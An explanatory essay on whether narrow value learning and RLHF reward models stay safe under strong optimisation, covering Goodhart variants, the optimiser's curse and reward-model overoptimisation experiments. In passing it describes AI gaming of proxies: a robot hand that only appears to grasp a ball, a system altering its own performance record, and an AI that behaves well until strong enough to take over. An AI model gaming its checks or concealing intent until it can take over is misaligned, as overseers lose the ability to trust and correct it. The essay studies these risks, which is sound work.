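# Can Narrow Value Learning Be Safe When the System Is Far More Capable Than Its Designers?

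## What narrow value learning is and why greater capability tests it

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system work out what people want from evidence, instead of having programmers write it all down. The evidence may be demonstrations of a task, choices between two outputs, corrections, or a yes or no. Researchers split the field by how much they expect the system to learn. In narrow value learning, the system learns to do what people want within a limited range of situations or subgoals. In ambitious value learning, it learns a standard that could rank any outcome, however unfamiliar, the way people would want.

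Suppose someone asks an assistant program to book her a dentist's appointment for Tuesday. A narrow learner learns that she wants Tuesday, that she would rather not inconvenience anyone, and perhaps that she hates early mornings. An ambitious learner tries to work out what she wants from her life, and from the world after her death, and treats the appointment as one means to that. If it concluded that she would be better off in another city, it might start arranging the move.

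### Two meanings of "narrow"

The example of the Tuesday appointment comes from *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, a 2015 essay on the website Arbital by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The narrow system he describes learns the subgoals a person is actually pursuing, such as getting the appointment or fixing a bug without creating new ones. It may correct what she would recognise as errors. It does not pursue very different short-term goals, even if it predicts that they would serve her long-term values better.

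Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, defined narrow value learning differently. In *What is narrow value learning?*, Shah (2019) described it as learning that produces the behaviour people want in some narrow domain, with no expectation that the good behaviour carries over to novel circumstances. He referred to behaviour rather than inferred preferences so that the definition would include imitation learning, in which a system copies its supervisor and may not explicitly represent her preferences. On this definition, narrowness is a matter of degree. A program that works out which food someone likes is very narrow, while one that works out her life goals and helps her reach them is hardly narrow at all. Shah granted that if the domain included every possible input, the result would amount to ambitious value learning plus some way of putting it into practice.

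A reader pointed out in a comment on the essay that Shah's definition includes plain imitation and systems that act on approval, while Christiano's seems to exclude them. Shah replied that he thought both definitions described the same thing, since a good enough imitator would have to learn a person's instrumental goals anyway. But the difference matters for safety. "Stay in control of the machines you deploy" is narrow in Christiano's sense because it is a subgoal, but about as broad as possible in Shah's because it applies in every situation a machine could reach. If a system learned this subgoal from office work and then met something quite unlike office work, its goal would still be narrow in Christiano's sense, but that would not guarantee how the system behaved.

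Shah counts nearly all practical work on learning preferences as narrow, including most inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain someone's behaviour. *What is ambitious value learning?* (Shah, 2018) describes the ambitious alternative as learning a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, that captures what humans care about. On this account, strong optimisation would be welcome if the function were correct, because a system maximising it could do better for people than they could do for themselves.

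Christiano thought the project very hard. It requires settling questions that people have not settled, such as how to weigh their own welfare against that of others, and then extrapolating the answers to population ethics and unforeseen technologies. He could not see how to do it even with unlimited computing power. Shah added that a good utility function would make a system safe only if we assume unlimited computing power and data. A real system might act on its estimate of the utility function before the estimate had settled, or meet situations in which the estimate no longer held.

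### Christiano's case for the narrow approach, and his doubt

Christiano argued that a system can get further without meeting the full standard than it first appears. People have many clear instrumental goals, which they want as a means to almost anything else, such as remaining in effective control of their AI systems, acquiring resources and influence, and understanding the world and their own wishes better. A system that had learned these goals well could use all its ingenuity to pursue them. Its users would not necessarily fall behind competitors, and whatever the system acquired would stay under meaningful human control, if that is what the users want.

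Nobody has to settle population ethics for this. Nor, Christiano thought, does the system have to guess about cases radically unlike its training, because it can go on collecting data and asking its users questions as circumstances change. What it does need is a robust grasp of a concept like "meaningful control", robust enough to withstand a very thorough search for ways to satisfy it. (Critics add that a subgoal can go stale once the reason for it has gone.)

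Christiano also proposed using inferred preferences to guide deliberation. A system that doesn't know what someone would want for a civilisation a thousand years from now can still notice that she has misread a figure or contradicted what she said an hour ago. Such mistakes presumably run against her short-term objectives, so the system can help remove them without knowing her deepest values. If she also had a great deal of time, a large community of advisers and automated tools, her conclusions could serve as a definition of value, in which an outcome is good to the extent that she would judge it good after extensive deliberation. Narrow value learning would then achieve the goal of ambitious value learning. The proposal assumes that people deliberate well once their mistakes are removed, which is not obvious. Some people may reason soundly now only because they lack the means to make rash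 changes to their own minds.

One remaining possibility is what Christiano called bootstrapping, in which people working with AI assistants form and carry out very sophisticated plans. They may then need the assistants' help only with short-term goals, because people do the long-term planning themselves. How reassuring this is depends on whether people can understand the plans they nominally make.

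In the same essay, Christiano wrote that it was "not clear that anything short of the maximally ambitious approach" could solve the problem people ultimately care about. His reason was that a sufficiently clever machine could make much better long-term plans than humans can and find ways of doing a task that no human would have thought of, and people will want to use both. Fixing errors that a person would recognise on sight falls well short of that. He still expected effective narrow value learning to make even superintelligent systems much easier to control, but he admitted that researchers did not understand the connection very well.

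### What "far more capable" changes

An assistant program that compares the six free appointment slots at one clinic can do little damage, whatever it has mislearned. A program far more capable than its designers differs from it in several ways, which cause different kinds of damage.

A more capable program searches more options. Whatever it learned about its user is a proxy for what she actually wants, which she could never write down completely. Every proxy has errors, and a program that compares a hundred thousand plans has many more chances to find one that scores well because of an error than a program that compares six.

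A more capable program could also use unfamiliar methods, such as talking another patient into giving up a slot, writing to the clinic in the user's name, or altering the clinic's booking software. No human assistant had tried these, so they were absent from the training examples and lie outside the training distribution, the range of situations from which the examples came. Narrow value learning, as Shah defines it, does not guarantee the behavior the user wants outside that range.

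Greater capability also means that the people judging the program can no longer check its results. Shah's explanation of how a narrow learner could outdo its supervisor relied on the fact that she can often evaluate behaviour she could not perform, as a diner can judge a soup she could not cook. But she cannot judge a plan this way if it has ten thousand steps or its effects arrive in twenty years. Her ratings then record how good the result looks to her, and the proxy can drift away from the true objective without anyone noticing. Christiano's hope that systems will keep asking their users questions has the same problem, since an answer is only as good as the user's understanding of what the system is asking about.

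These changes don't have to happen together. A chess program searches an enormous number of moves, but every one of them is legal, and anyone who knows the rules can see who won. Superhuman skill at chess is therefore not much of a test for narrow value learning. The hard case is a system that searches widely among plans no one has tried, for results no one can verify.

### Goodhart's law in its mild form

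Goodhart's law is the usual name for what happens when someone optimizes hard for a proxy. In a 1975 remark about British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart said that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The popular version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces it to a reformulation by Keith Hoskin that Marilyn Strathern made widely known.

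The slogan covers several mechanisms. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant (2017) distinguished four: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) gave them simple formal models in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They noted that how much all four matter depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy, so they thought the subject especially critical for AI.

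Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the proxy differs from the goal at all. If the proxy equals the true value plus noise, choosing a high proxy score selects partly for true value and partly for lucky noise. Height helps in basketball, for example, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player. Garrabrant called this by far the most benign of the four types, because the option with the highest proxy score is still the best bet. A reply to him, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that it does not feel like what the original law was about. The objection has some merit, since the relationship between proxy and goal does not collapse and the chooser only gets less true value than the proxy score indicated.

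Decision analysts call the same effect the optimiser's curse, a name that comes from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). Someone who has an unbiased estimate of each option's value, meaning one that is right on average, and always takes the option with the highest estimate will still be disappointed on average. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. If A is the chosen option and B is the truly best one, A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is at most B's. A's estimate therefore exceeds A's true value by at least as much as B's estimate exceeds B's. Since that excess averages zero for B, it averages zero or more for A.

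The disappointment grows with the number of options. When all the options have the same true value and the errors are independent and normal, Smith and Winkler put it at 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates with three options and 1.54 with ten. It shrinks when the options differ widely in true value, because the best one then tends to be chosen anyway, and when the errors are positively correlated.

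The choice cannot matter in that set-up because all the options are equal. In a more useful case, each option has its own true value V and error E, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the system sees only the proxy score U = V + E. The variances add, so U has variance 2 and standard deviation √2, or about 1.41.

Now suppose the system picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 options. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a formula by which the highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24. The standard deviation of U is about 1.41, so the winning score averages about 4.6. V and E contribute equally to the spread of U, so the best estimate of V given U is U/2, and the winner's true value averages about 2.3.

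| Options compared | Average proxy score of the winner | Average true value of the winner | Average true value of the best option available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Half of the apparent success is error at every scale, but an option worth 2.3 is still far better than an average one, worth 0. Searching more widely keeps improving the result, though by less and less. Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* shows these diminishing returns using an upper bound of √(2 ln n) on the expected maximum of n draws. The system also captures about 71 per cent of what a perfect judge would get from the same options, whether it compares ten or a million. If every proxy behaved like this, a far more capable narrow learner would disappoint its designers but still serve them well. Whether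 such a learner is safe depends on when further search starts to make outcomes worse.

Optimisation pressure is how strongly a system selects for high proxy scores. Counting options is a convenient way to measure it, but only when the system picks from a list. For a system that training has gradually reshaped, researchers often use KL divergence to measure how far its behaviour has moved from a base policy, the familiar behaviour it started from. The KL divergence of a new probability distribution from an old one is the average, over outcomes drawn from the new one, of the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the old. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as the new one gives more probability to outcomes that were rare under the old. For example, a system confined to the top thousandth of its former outputs, with their relative probabilities unchanged,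 has moved about 10 bits, or 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

### How the mild case turns bad

The worked example assumes that score and value are related in the same way everywhere. Extremal Goodhart occurs when that relationship changes at the extremes. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, stood 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk, so a scout who selected strongly enough for height would eventually have signed a man who could barely play. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished two ways this can happen. In the first, the learned relationship was only an approximation, like a straight line fitted to the flat part of a curve, and selection reaches the part where the curve bends. In the second, the learned relationship was correct for the observed region, but a different one holds beyond it.

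Garrabrant also described a mathematical version that starts from the mild case. The proxy and true value are correlated and normally distributed as before, but only points within some large distance of the centre are possible. Sampling more options and choosing the one with the highest proxy score at first raises both values. With enough samples, however, the chosen option is close to the possible point with the highest proxy score, where the true value is back at zero. This happens because the limit on what is possible now determines the choice, and the correlation no longer matters.

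Zero is the value of an average option in this example, so the search has produced no gain, but also no harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this the weak form of the law. In the strong form, over-optimising damages the true goal. They prove that which form occurs depends on how heavy the tail of the error is.

For a designer, the worst feature of the extremal kind is that it gives little warning. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that it involves a sharp change in behaviour as a system scales up, which is harder to anticipate than the steady regressional discount. Tests on a weaker system may show only the mild case because that system never reached the point where the behaviour changes.

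Causal Goodhart arises when a system acts on the world to raise its score, rather than only choosing among existing options as in the worked example. A person makes this mistake if they notice that basketball players are tall and take up basketball to grow taller. In 2017 Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) offers a hypothetical one involving a reward model, a network trained to predict how highly people would rate an output. Informative answers may tend to be both longer and better, so the network may learn to reward length. Optimizing for the score then produces longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a cruder variety, in which a teacher changes the grades. Any system with access to the record of its own performance could do the same.

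Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent that arranges for high proxy scores to coincide with its own goals, as when an aspiring basketball player lies about his height. Garrabrant's more serious example is an AI system that does what people want only while it is too weak to take over. Its good behaviour in training is little evidence of what it will do later, and a proxy that worked while the system was weak fails because the system has become strong. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says that its experiments probably do not capture this effect, because its models were not powerful enough to carry out such strategies, and warns that the regularities it measured might break down for models that are.

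Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, combined the optimiser's curse with Goodhart's law and called the result Goodhart's curse. A powerful system that optimises a proxy will, in effect, seek out the places where the proxy overstates the true objective, even without ill will, because many of the highest scores are there. A wider search finds more of these places, including smaller flaws that a weaker system would miss.

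Optimisation can do worse than chance even with ten options, no adversary and no change of regime, if the system's estimates are least accurate for the bad options. In an example of Yudkowsky's, five of ten possible actions are worth 10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth −20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 100. Every estimate is unbiased and every error is normal, as in the mild case, but the errors are no longer all the same size. A system that takes the highest estimate will choose a bad action about nine times in ten, with an average result of about −17. Choosing at random would average −5.

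Smith and Winkler's remedy for their version of the problem is to combine each estimate with a prior belief about how good such options usually are, discounting the noisiest estimates most. With the right prior and the right error sizes, the curse disappears, and in Yudkowsky's example the five wild estimates would lose most of their appeal. Ben-Haim asks where those probability distributions are supposed to come from. This difficulty is acute for a narrow learner, because its errors are likely to be largest on options unlike anything in its training, where it also has the least evidence about how large they are. If it underestimates its errors in even one region of a very wide search, it will discount the estimates there too little, and the search will tend to end up in that region.

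None of this proves that a strong optimiser with an imperfect proxy must do harm. In the worked example it does no harm, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody had yet convincingly stated the exact conditions under which his curse applies.

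## Reward models trained on human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of making language models follow instructions, is narrow value learning in Shah's sense. People compare a limited set of answers, a network learns to predict their choices, and an optimiser then trains a language model to produce answers that the network scores highly. Researchers can repeat that last step at any strength to measure how harder optimisation affects a learned proxy.

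### From comparisons to a score

Developers start with a language model already trained on a large body of text and fine-tune it on answers that people wrote. The result is the base policy (a policy is the rule a system uses to choose its outputs). The base policy produces two answers to the same prompt, and a labeller picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these comparisons.

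To build the reward model, they take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the network until its numbers predict the labellers' choices. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the score. Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of 1 means 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 means 95 per cent. Only the difference counts, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. The reward model learns which of two answers people tend to choose, but not whether either answer was any good.

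Developers commonly optimise against the score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the unchanged policy produces n answers to a prompt, and a program keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the policy answers prompts over thousands of rounds, and each round changes it slightly to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows with the policy's KL divergence from the base policy.

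*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions against treating the second method as ordinary supervised training with a different loss. The policy learns from answers it samples itself. As it changes, those answers drift away from the ones the labellers compared, so the reward model has to score text unlike anything it was trained on.

### The 2022 experiment

Finding out when the true objective starts to fall requires measuring it repeatedly during optimisation, which is very expensive with human judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million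 to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised GPT-3 language models against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, two simple formulas fit the gain R in gold reward:

- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

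The constant a sets how fast the gain rises at first, b sets how soon it turns downward, and both depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues guessed the best-of-n formula from runs with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested it on a run with 60,000, so it was a real prediction for the larger run.

For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. With the invented constants a = 1 and b = 0.25, the formula gives these results:

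| d | KL divergence (nats) | Answers sampled per prompt | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |
| 5 | 25 | about 200 billion | −1.25 |

Sampling 22,000 answers does no better here than sampling six, and beyond 24 million the user would be better off taking the first answer. Few people will use the compute needed to generate 24 million answers to one question, so best-of-n sampling is unlikely to reach that point in practice. Reinforcement learning lacks this protection because each step starts from the policy the previous step produced, and without a penalty the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

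The reinforcement learning curve also falls more gently. It peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance, rather than twice that distance. The formula cannot hold very close to the base policy, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both when gold reward rose and when it fell. KL divergence is therefore a poor measure for comparing optimisation pressure between methods, though it works well for comparisons within a single method. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

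The mild case of Goodhart's law cannot fully explain the fall in the gold score, because in that case the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attributed the shortfall in *a* to regressional Goodhart and expected extremal Goodhart to be mostly responsible for *b*. This is an interpretation of the curves that they did not test separately.

Larger proxies did better. The constant b shrank smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. More comparisons also helped, but only past about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance.

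Policy size is the more relevant variable for a system far more capable than its designers. With the proxy fixed at 12 million parameters, Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same too. This suggests that a more capable policy doesn't exploit a flawed proxy any more than a less capable one. But the comparison covered only two sizes and used the same search method for both, so the larger policy had more knowledge but no new way to find high scores. The experiment didn't test a system that could plan how to raise its score.

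Gao and colleagues also calculated how much new human comparisons should help. Suppose developers split the distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model before each one. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is d(a − b·log d + b·log k). The new comparisons therefore recover b·d·log k, which gives some support to Christiano's hope that a narrow learner can keep consulting its users. They do not reduce the part of the error in a, and Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail when the rounds become very short.

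### Removing the reward model, or using several

Direct alignment methods adjust the policy straight from the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but the policy itself still contains a proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested these methods, using GPT-4's judgements of the answers as the gold standard, and found the same rise and fall. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic. A correction for length, meant to stop the policy from winning by writing more, did not cure the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

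Another remedy is to train several reward models and distrust answers they disagree on. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data with different random starting points. To combine the scores, they compared using the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose one of five reward models scores an answer 5 and the other four score it 1, while all five score a second answer 1.5. The first answer has the higher mean, 1.8 to 1.5, only because of one faulty score. The second has the higher minimum, 1.5 to 1. It also scores higher under the third rule, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. With a multiple of one half, the value that worked best for best-of-n sampling in these experiments, the first answer scores 0.52 and the second 1.5.

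Coste and colleagues used a gold model of 7 billion parameters and flipped a quarter of its labels at random, because human labellers often disagree on about that share of comparisons. With up to 12,500 answers per prompt, they saw no overoptimisation under either cautious rule, but the mean still overoptimised on the noisy labels. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but removed it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which clearly reduced performance.

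These are good results for a method that needs few resources, but they depend on the models making different mistakes. The lowest score protects against an overrated answer only if at least one of the five models doesn't overrate it. Models that learned from the same comparisons will share whatever errors those comparisons contain. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in the title of a 2023 paper that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites that paper among the work on this remedy.

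The problem persists with newer base models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a best-of-n test on two small models from Google's Gemma family, with up to 405 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Of the three reward models tested, the standard Bradley–Terry model gave its chosen answers the highest proxy scores, but those answers got the lowest gold scores. A developer comparing the reward models by their own scores would therefore have chosen the worst one.

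### How much the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of data affects the gain. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026, in which the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may use. The gain is therefore limited by the smaller of log M and K.

They derived this in a simple model where every possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. The first limit comes from the search, since a policy with a KL divergence of K nats from one that uses no information about reward can gain at most σ√(2K) in true reward on average, however good its information is.

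The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The system has no evidence about any other answer, so choosing one yields only the average reward. At most, it can find the best of the roughly 2pM relevant answers that labellers saw, which gives a gain of at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). This is the same slow growth as in the previous section's table of options.

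Suppose there are 300,000 comparisons and p is one in a thousand (an invented figure). The data then support a gain of at most 3.6σ, which takes about 6.4 nats of optimisation to reach. Ten times as many comparisons would raise that limit only to 4.2σ. When M is large, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power, so a thousand would have to become a trillion. For developers, this means the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a larger budget adds risk without any further gain that the data can support.

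Aouad and colleagues then repeated the gold-model experiment with far larger and newer models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and they trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the labels. For each number of pairs, M, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. Plain log M explained 99.0 per cent, and did slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy. The experiment is convincing evidence that returns to data diminish very fast, but weaker evidence that the formula should include the square root.

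The law gives the height of the peak but doesn't describe what happens beyond it. In the construction that reaches the limit, the proxy is the correct average of the true reward given the data, much like the discounted estimates that Smith and Winkler recommended. As such a proxy is optimised harder, the gain levels off but never falls. The fall in measured curves must therefore come from networks whose scores are not correct averages. A far more capable optimiser gains nothing from its extra power in the ideal case, and with a real network it may lose what a weaker one gained.

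### Light and heavy tails

Past the peak, the outcome depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the proxy reward U into true utility V and error E, as in the earlier worked example, but considers different distributions for the error. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds a given value shrinks more slowly than any exponential as that value grows. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

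When the error in the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can earn very high proxy reward while hardly differing from the base policy. Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, so that one base-policy answer in a billion has an error above 1,000. Suppose the new policy answers exactly as the base policy does, except that one answer in a hundred has an error that large. Average proxy reward rises by about 10 or more, and the KL divergence is about 0.15 nats. If instead one answer in 10,000 has an error above 100,000, the average rises by at least as much and the KL divergence drops to about 0.002 nats. Kwa and colleagues proved that, with ever rarer and larger errors, proxy reward can grow without bound while the KL divergence goes to zero. As long as true utility is light-tailed, it ends up no higher than under the base policy. If the error were normal with standard deviation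 1, the first of these changes would require a KL divergence of about 5,000 nats.

If the error instead has light tails and is independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit, the true utility of the best policy grows without bound as developers loosen the KL penalty. The same difference between light and heavy tails appears without a penalty, when a system picks at random among answers above a proxy threshold and the threshold rises, though the proof needs slightly stronger assumptions about the tails.

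The heavy-tailed theorem shows that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues thought it more likely that under an ordinary KL penalty, both reward and KL divergence would grow, so answers could still really improve. They were more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target. Once proxy reward is already very large, a policy trained this way can raise it further by making its rare errors more extreme while its other answers get worse.

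To see which case applies, they examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and 16,000 texts that a chat model had produced. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, though Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with extreme scores. A policy that used the best of these one time in a hundred would have diverged from the chat model by more than 13 nats and raised average reward by less than 0.03. Such a small gain for so large a divergence suggests that the tails are light.

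Light tails and errors independent of true utility would together rule out the fall that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are not independent. In one of their examples, true utility is normal with standard deviation 1. Answers whose utility lies between −1 and 1 get a normal error with standard deviation 2, and all other answers get an exact score. The error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of utility. But an extreme score almost always belongs to an ordinary answer with a large positive error, so under strong selection the expected utility falls back to zero. They also mention less reassuring explanations. OpenAI's models might have had heavier tails, or a stronger search might find extreme scores in open reward models, since nobody can check all of the more than 10^2000 possible strings.

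El-Mhamdi and Hoang reached a related result by asking whether the proxy and the goal still correlate among the top-scoring options. With normal errors, the correlation fades extremely slowly. If the goal has an upper limit and the error is exponential, the goal's value levels off. If the error follows a power law, the goal's value rises, then falls sharply to where it would have been without optimisation. A power-law error doesn't cause this fall if the goal has an even heavier tail, because the top-scoring options are then mostly very good ones.

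They also offer a rough rule for how selective one can safely be when errors have thick tails. If proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than about the top half may already do harm. A correlation of 0.99 allows selection down to about the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent requires 0.99995. The rule is only a guide, and in one of their examples harm began only under much stronger selection. Still, a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 would normally be considered excellent, and a system that searches millions of plans for the best one selects far more narrowly than the top 14 per cent.

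In their worst case, the error is no longer independent of the goal. It still averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is thicker where outcomes are worse. Optimising the proxy then drives the goal towards minus infinity, whereas the policies in Kwa and colleagues' heavy-tailed case only fail to improve on the base policy. A reward model whose largest errors fall on the worst answers could therefore be dangerous even if its average error and variance looked harmless.

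### What a gold model leaves out about people

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the main limitation of their method is that it measures the gap between a proxy and the labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people intend. They cite a robot hand trained on human feedback that learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. The labellers chose what looked like success, so a reward model could have predicted their choices perfectly and still rewarded the wrong behaviour.

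The gold model cannot reveal this kind of failure because it was itself trained on human comparisons. If labellers were biased towards confident answers, the gold model has probably inherited the bias, and a proxy that copies it loses no gold reward. The noisy labels in later experiments do not help much. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, and Aouad and colleagues drew theirs from the Bradley–Terry formula, which changed about a third of them. Random mistakes average out as comparisons accumulate, but when most labellers share a mistake, the reward model learns it more exactly with more data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends checking the final system against fresh human judgements, which helps only where people can judge the answers.

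A gold model also stays fixed while the policy changes, whereas people may change. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system whose suggestions gradually shift what its user wants. The developers' measure captured the user's underlying taste exactly but underestimated how strongly past suggestions would influence it. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal across 100,000 candidate algorithms. The candidate that scored highest on the measure, at about 61,000, scored only 986 on the true goal, where the best candidate scored more than 56,000. This is a toy model, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang did not offer it as compelling evidence about real systems.

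Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used actual human ratings, mostly of machine-written summaries, translations and stories. From a rated sample, they estimated how much gently optimising a proxy would improve human-judged quality, then checked the forecast on other items. With d as before, their formula for the gain is A·d + B·d², which is the best-of-n formula with B in place of −b. It predicted the gains better than the proxy's average agreement with people did on its own. When they trained a model instead of only reweighting existing texts, its gain, as scored by a reward model, was about half what the idealised calculation gave.

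The curve for real people therefore seems to start as the synthetic experiments suggest. But Choi and colleagues checked it only up to a KL divergence of 0.10 nats, and choosing the better of two answers produces a divergence of 0.19. They make no forecast for stronger optimisation.

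## Objectives that omit or misweigh what people value

Human comparisons teach a reward model only about qualities that differed between the answers people saw. If something people value never affected which answer they preferred, the model's score may give it no weight, and a strong optimiser may sacrifice it to raise the score. Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* makes a much broader claim, that a future without "detailed reliable inheritance" from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". One of his examples is a powerful system that shares every other human value but lacks boredom, and so fills the future with repetition. The essay relied on intuition, but later theorems about the claim make its assumptions easier to see.

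### When a proxy leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world by a list of attributes, each a number measuring something a person values. Her utility rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. Resources are limited, so a cost function, which also rises with every attribute, makes some states infeasible. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a machine a proxy for her utility that counts only some of the attributes. She knows only that the machine will move the world gradually through feasible states until the proxy is as high as it can go.

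If the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes, and so raise the proxy further, which means the state would not be final.

Omitting something people value from an objective need not be a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and no diversity or well-being. Total utility is then 14.1, only 29 per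 cent below its maximum.

The loss has no limit under a stronger condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require that, for every utility level u, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and are at least as good as u, ignoring the floors, is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that either violates the resource constraint or is worse than u. They prove that this condition holds exactly when, for every level u, every incomplete proxy and every attribute it omits, a low enough floor on that attribute guarantees that full optimisation ends with utility no higher than u. Choosing different attributes for an incomplete proxy does not prevent this, and neither does using a different optimisation algorithm.

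The proof compares the machine with a restricted one that never lets utility fall below u. The restricted machine has some best achievable proxy score. If the omitted attribute can go low enough, an unrestricted machine can beat that score by reducing the attribute a little further, so the highest proxy scores all belong to states with utility below u.

When the condition holds, the usual reason is diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the extra utility it yields per unit of extra cost. Suppose that utility and cost are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and that marginal costs never approach zero. Then the condition holds if every attribute's sensitivity only falls as the attribute grows, and approaches zero.

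Suppose four goods share a budget of 100, utility is the sum of the natural logarithms of their amounts, and the proxy includes only the first two goods.

| Amounts of the four goods | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 40, 40 | 4.6 | 12.0 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 6.4 | 12.9 |
| 40, 40, 10, 10 | 7.4 | 12.0 |
| 49, 49, 1, 1 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| 49.99, 49.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 7.8 | −1.4 |

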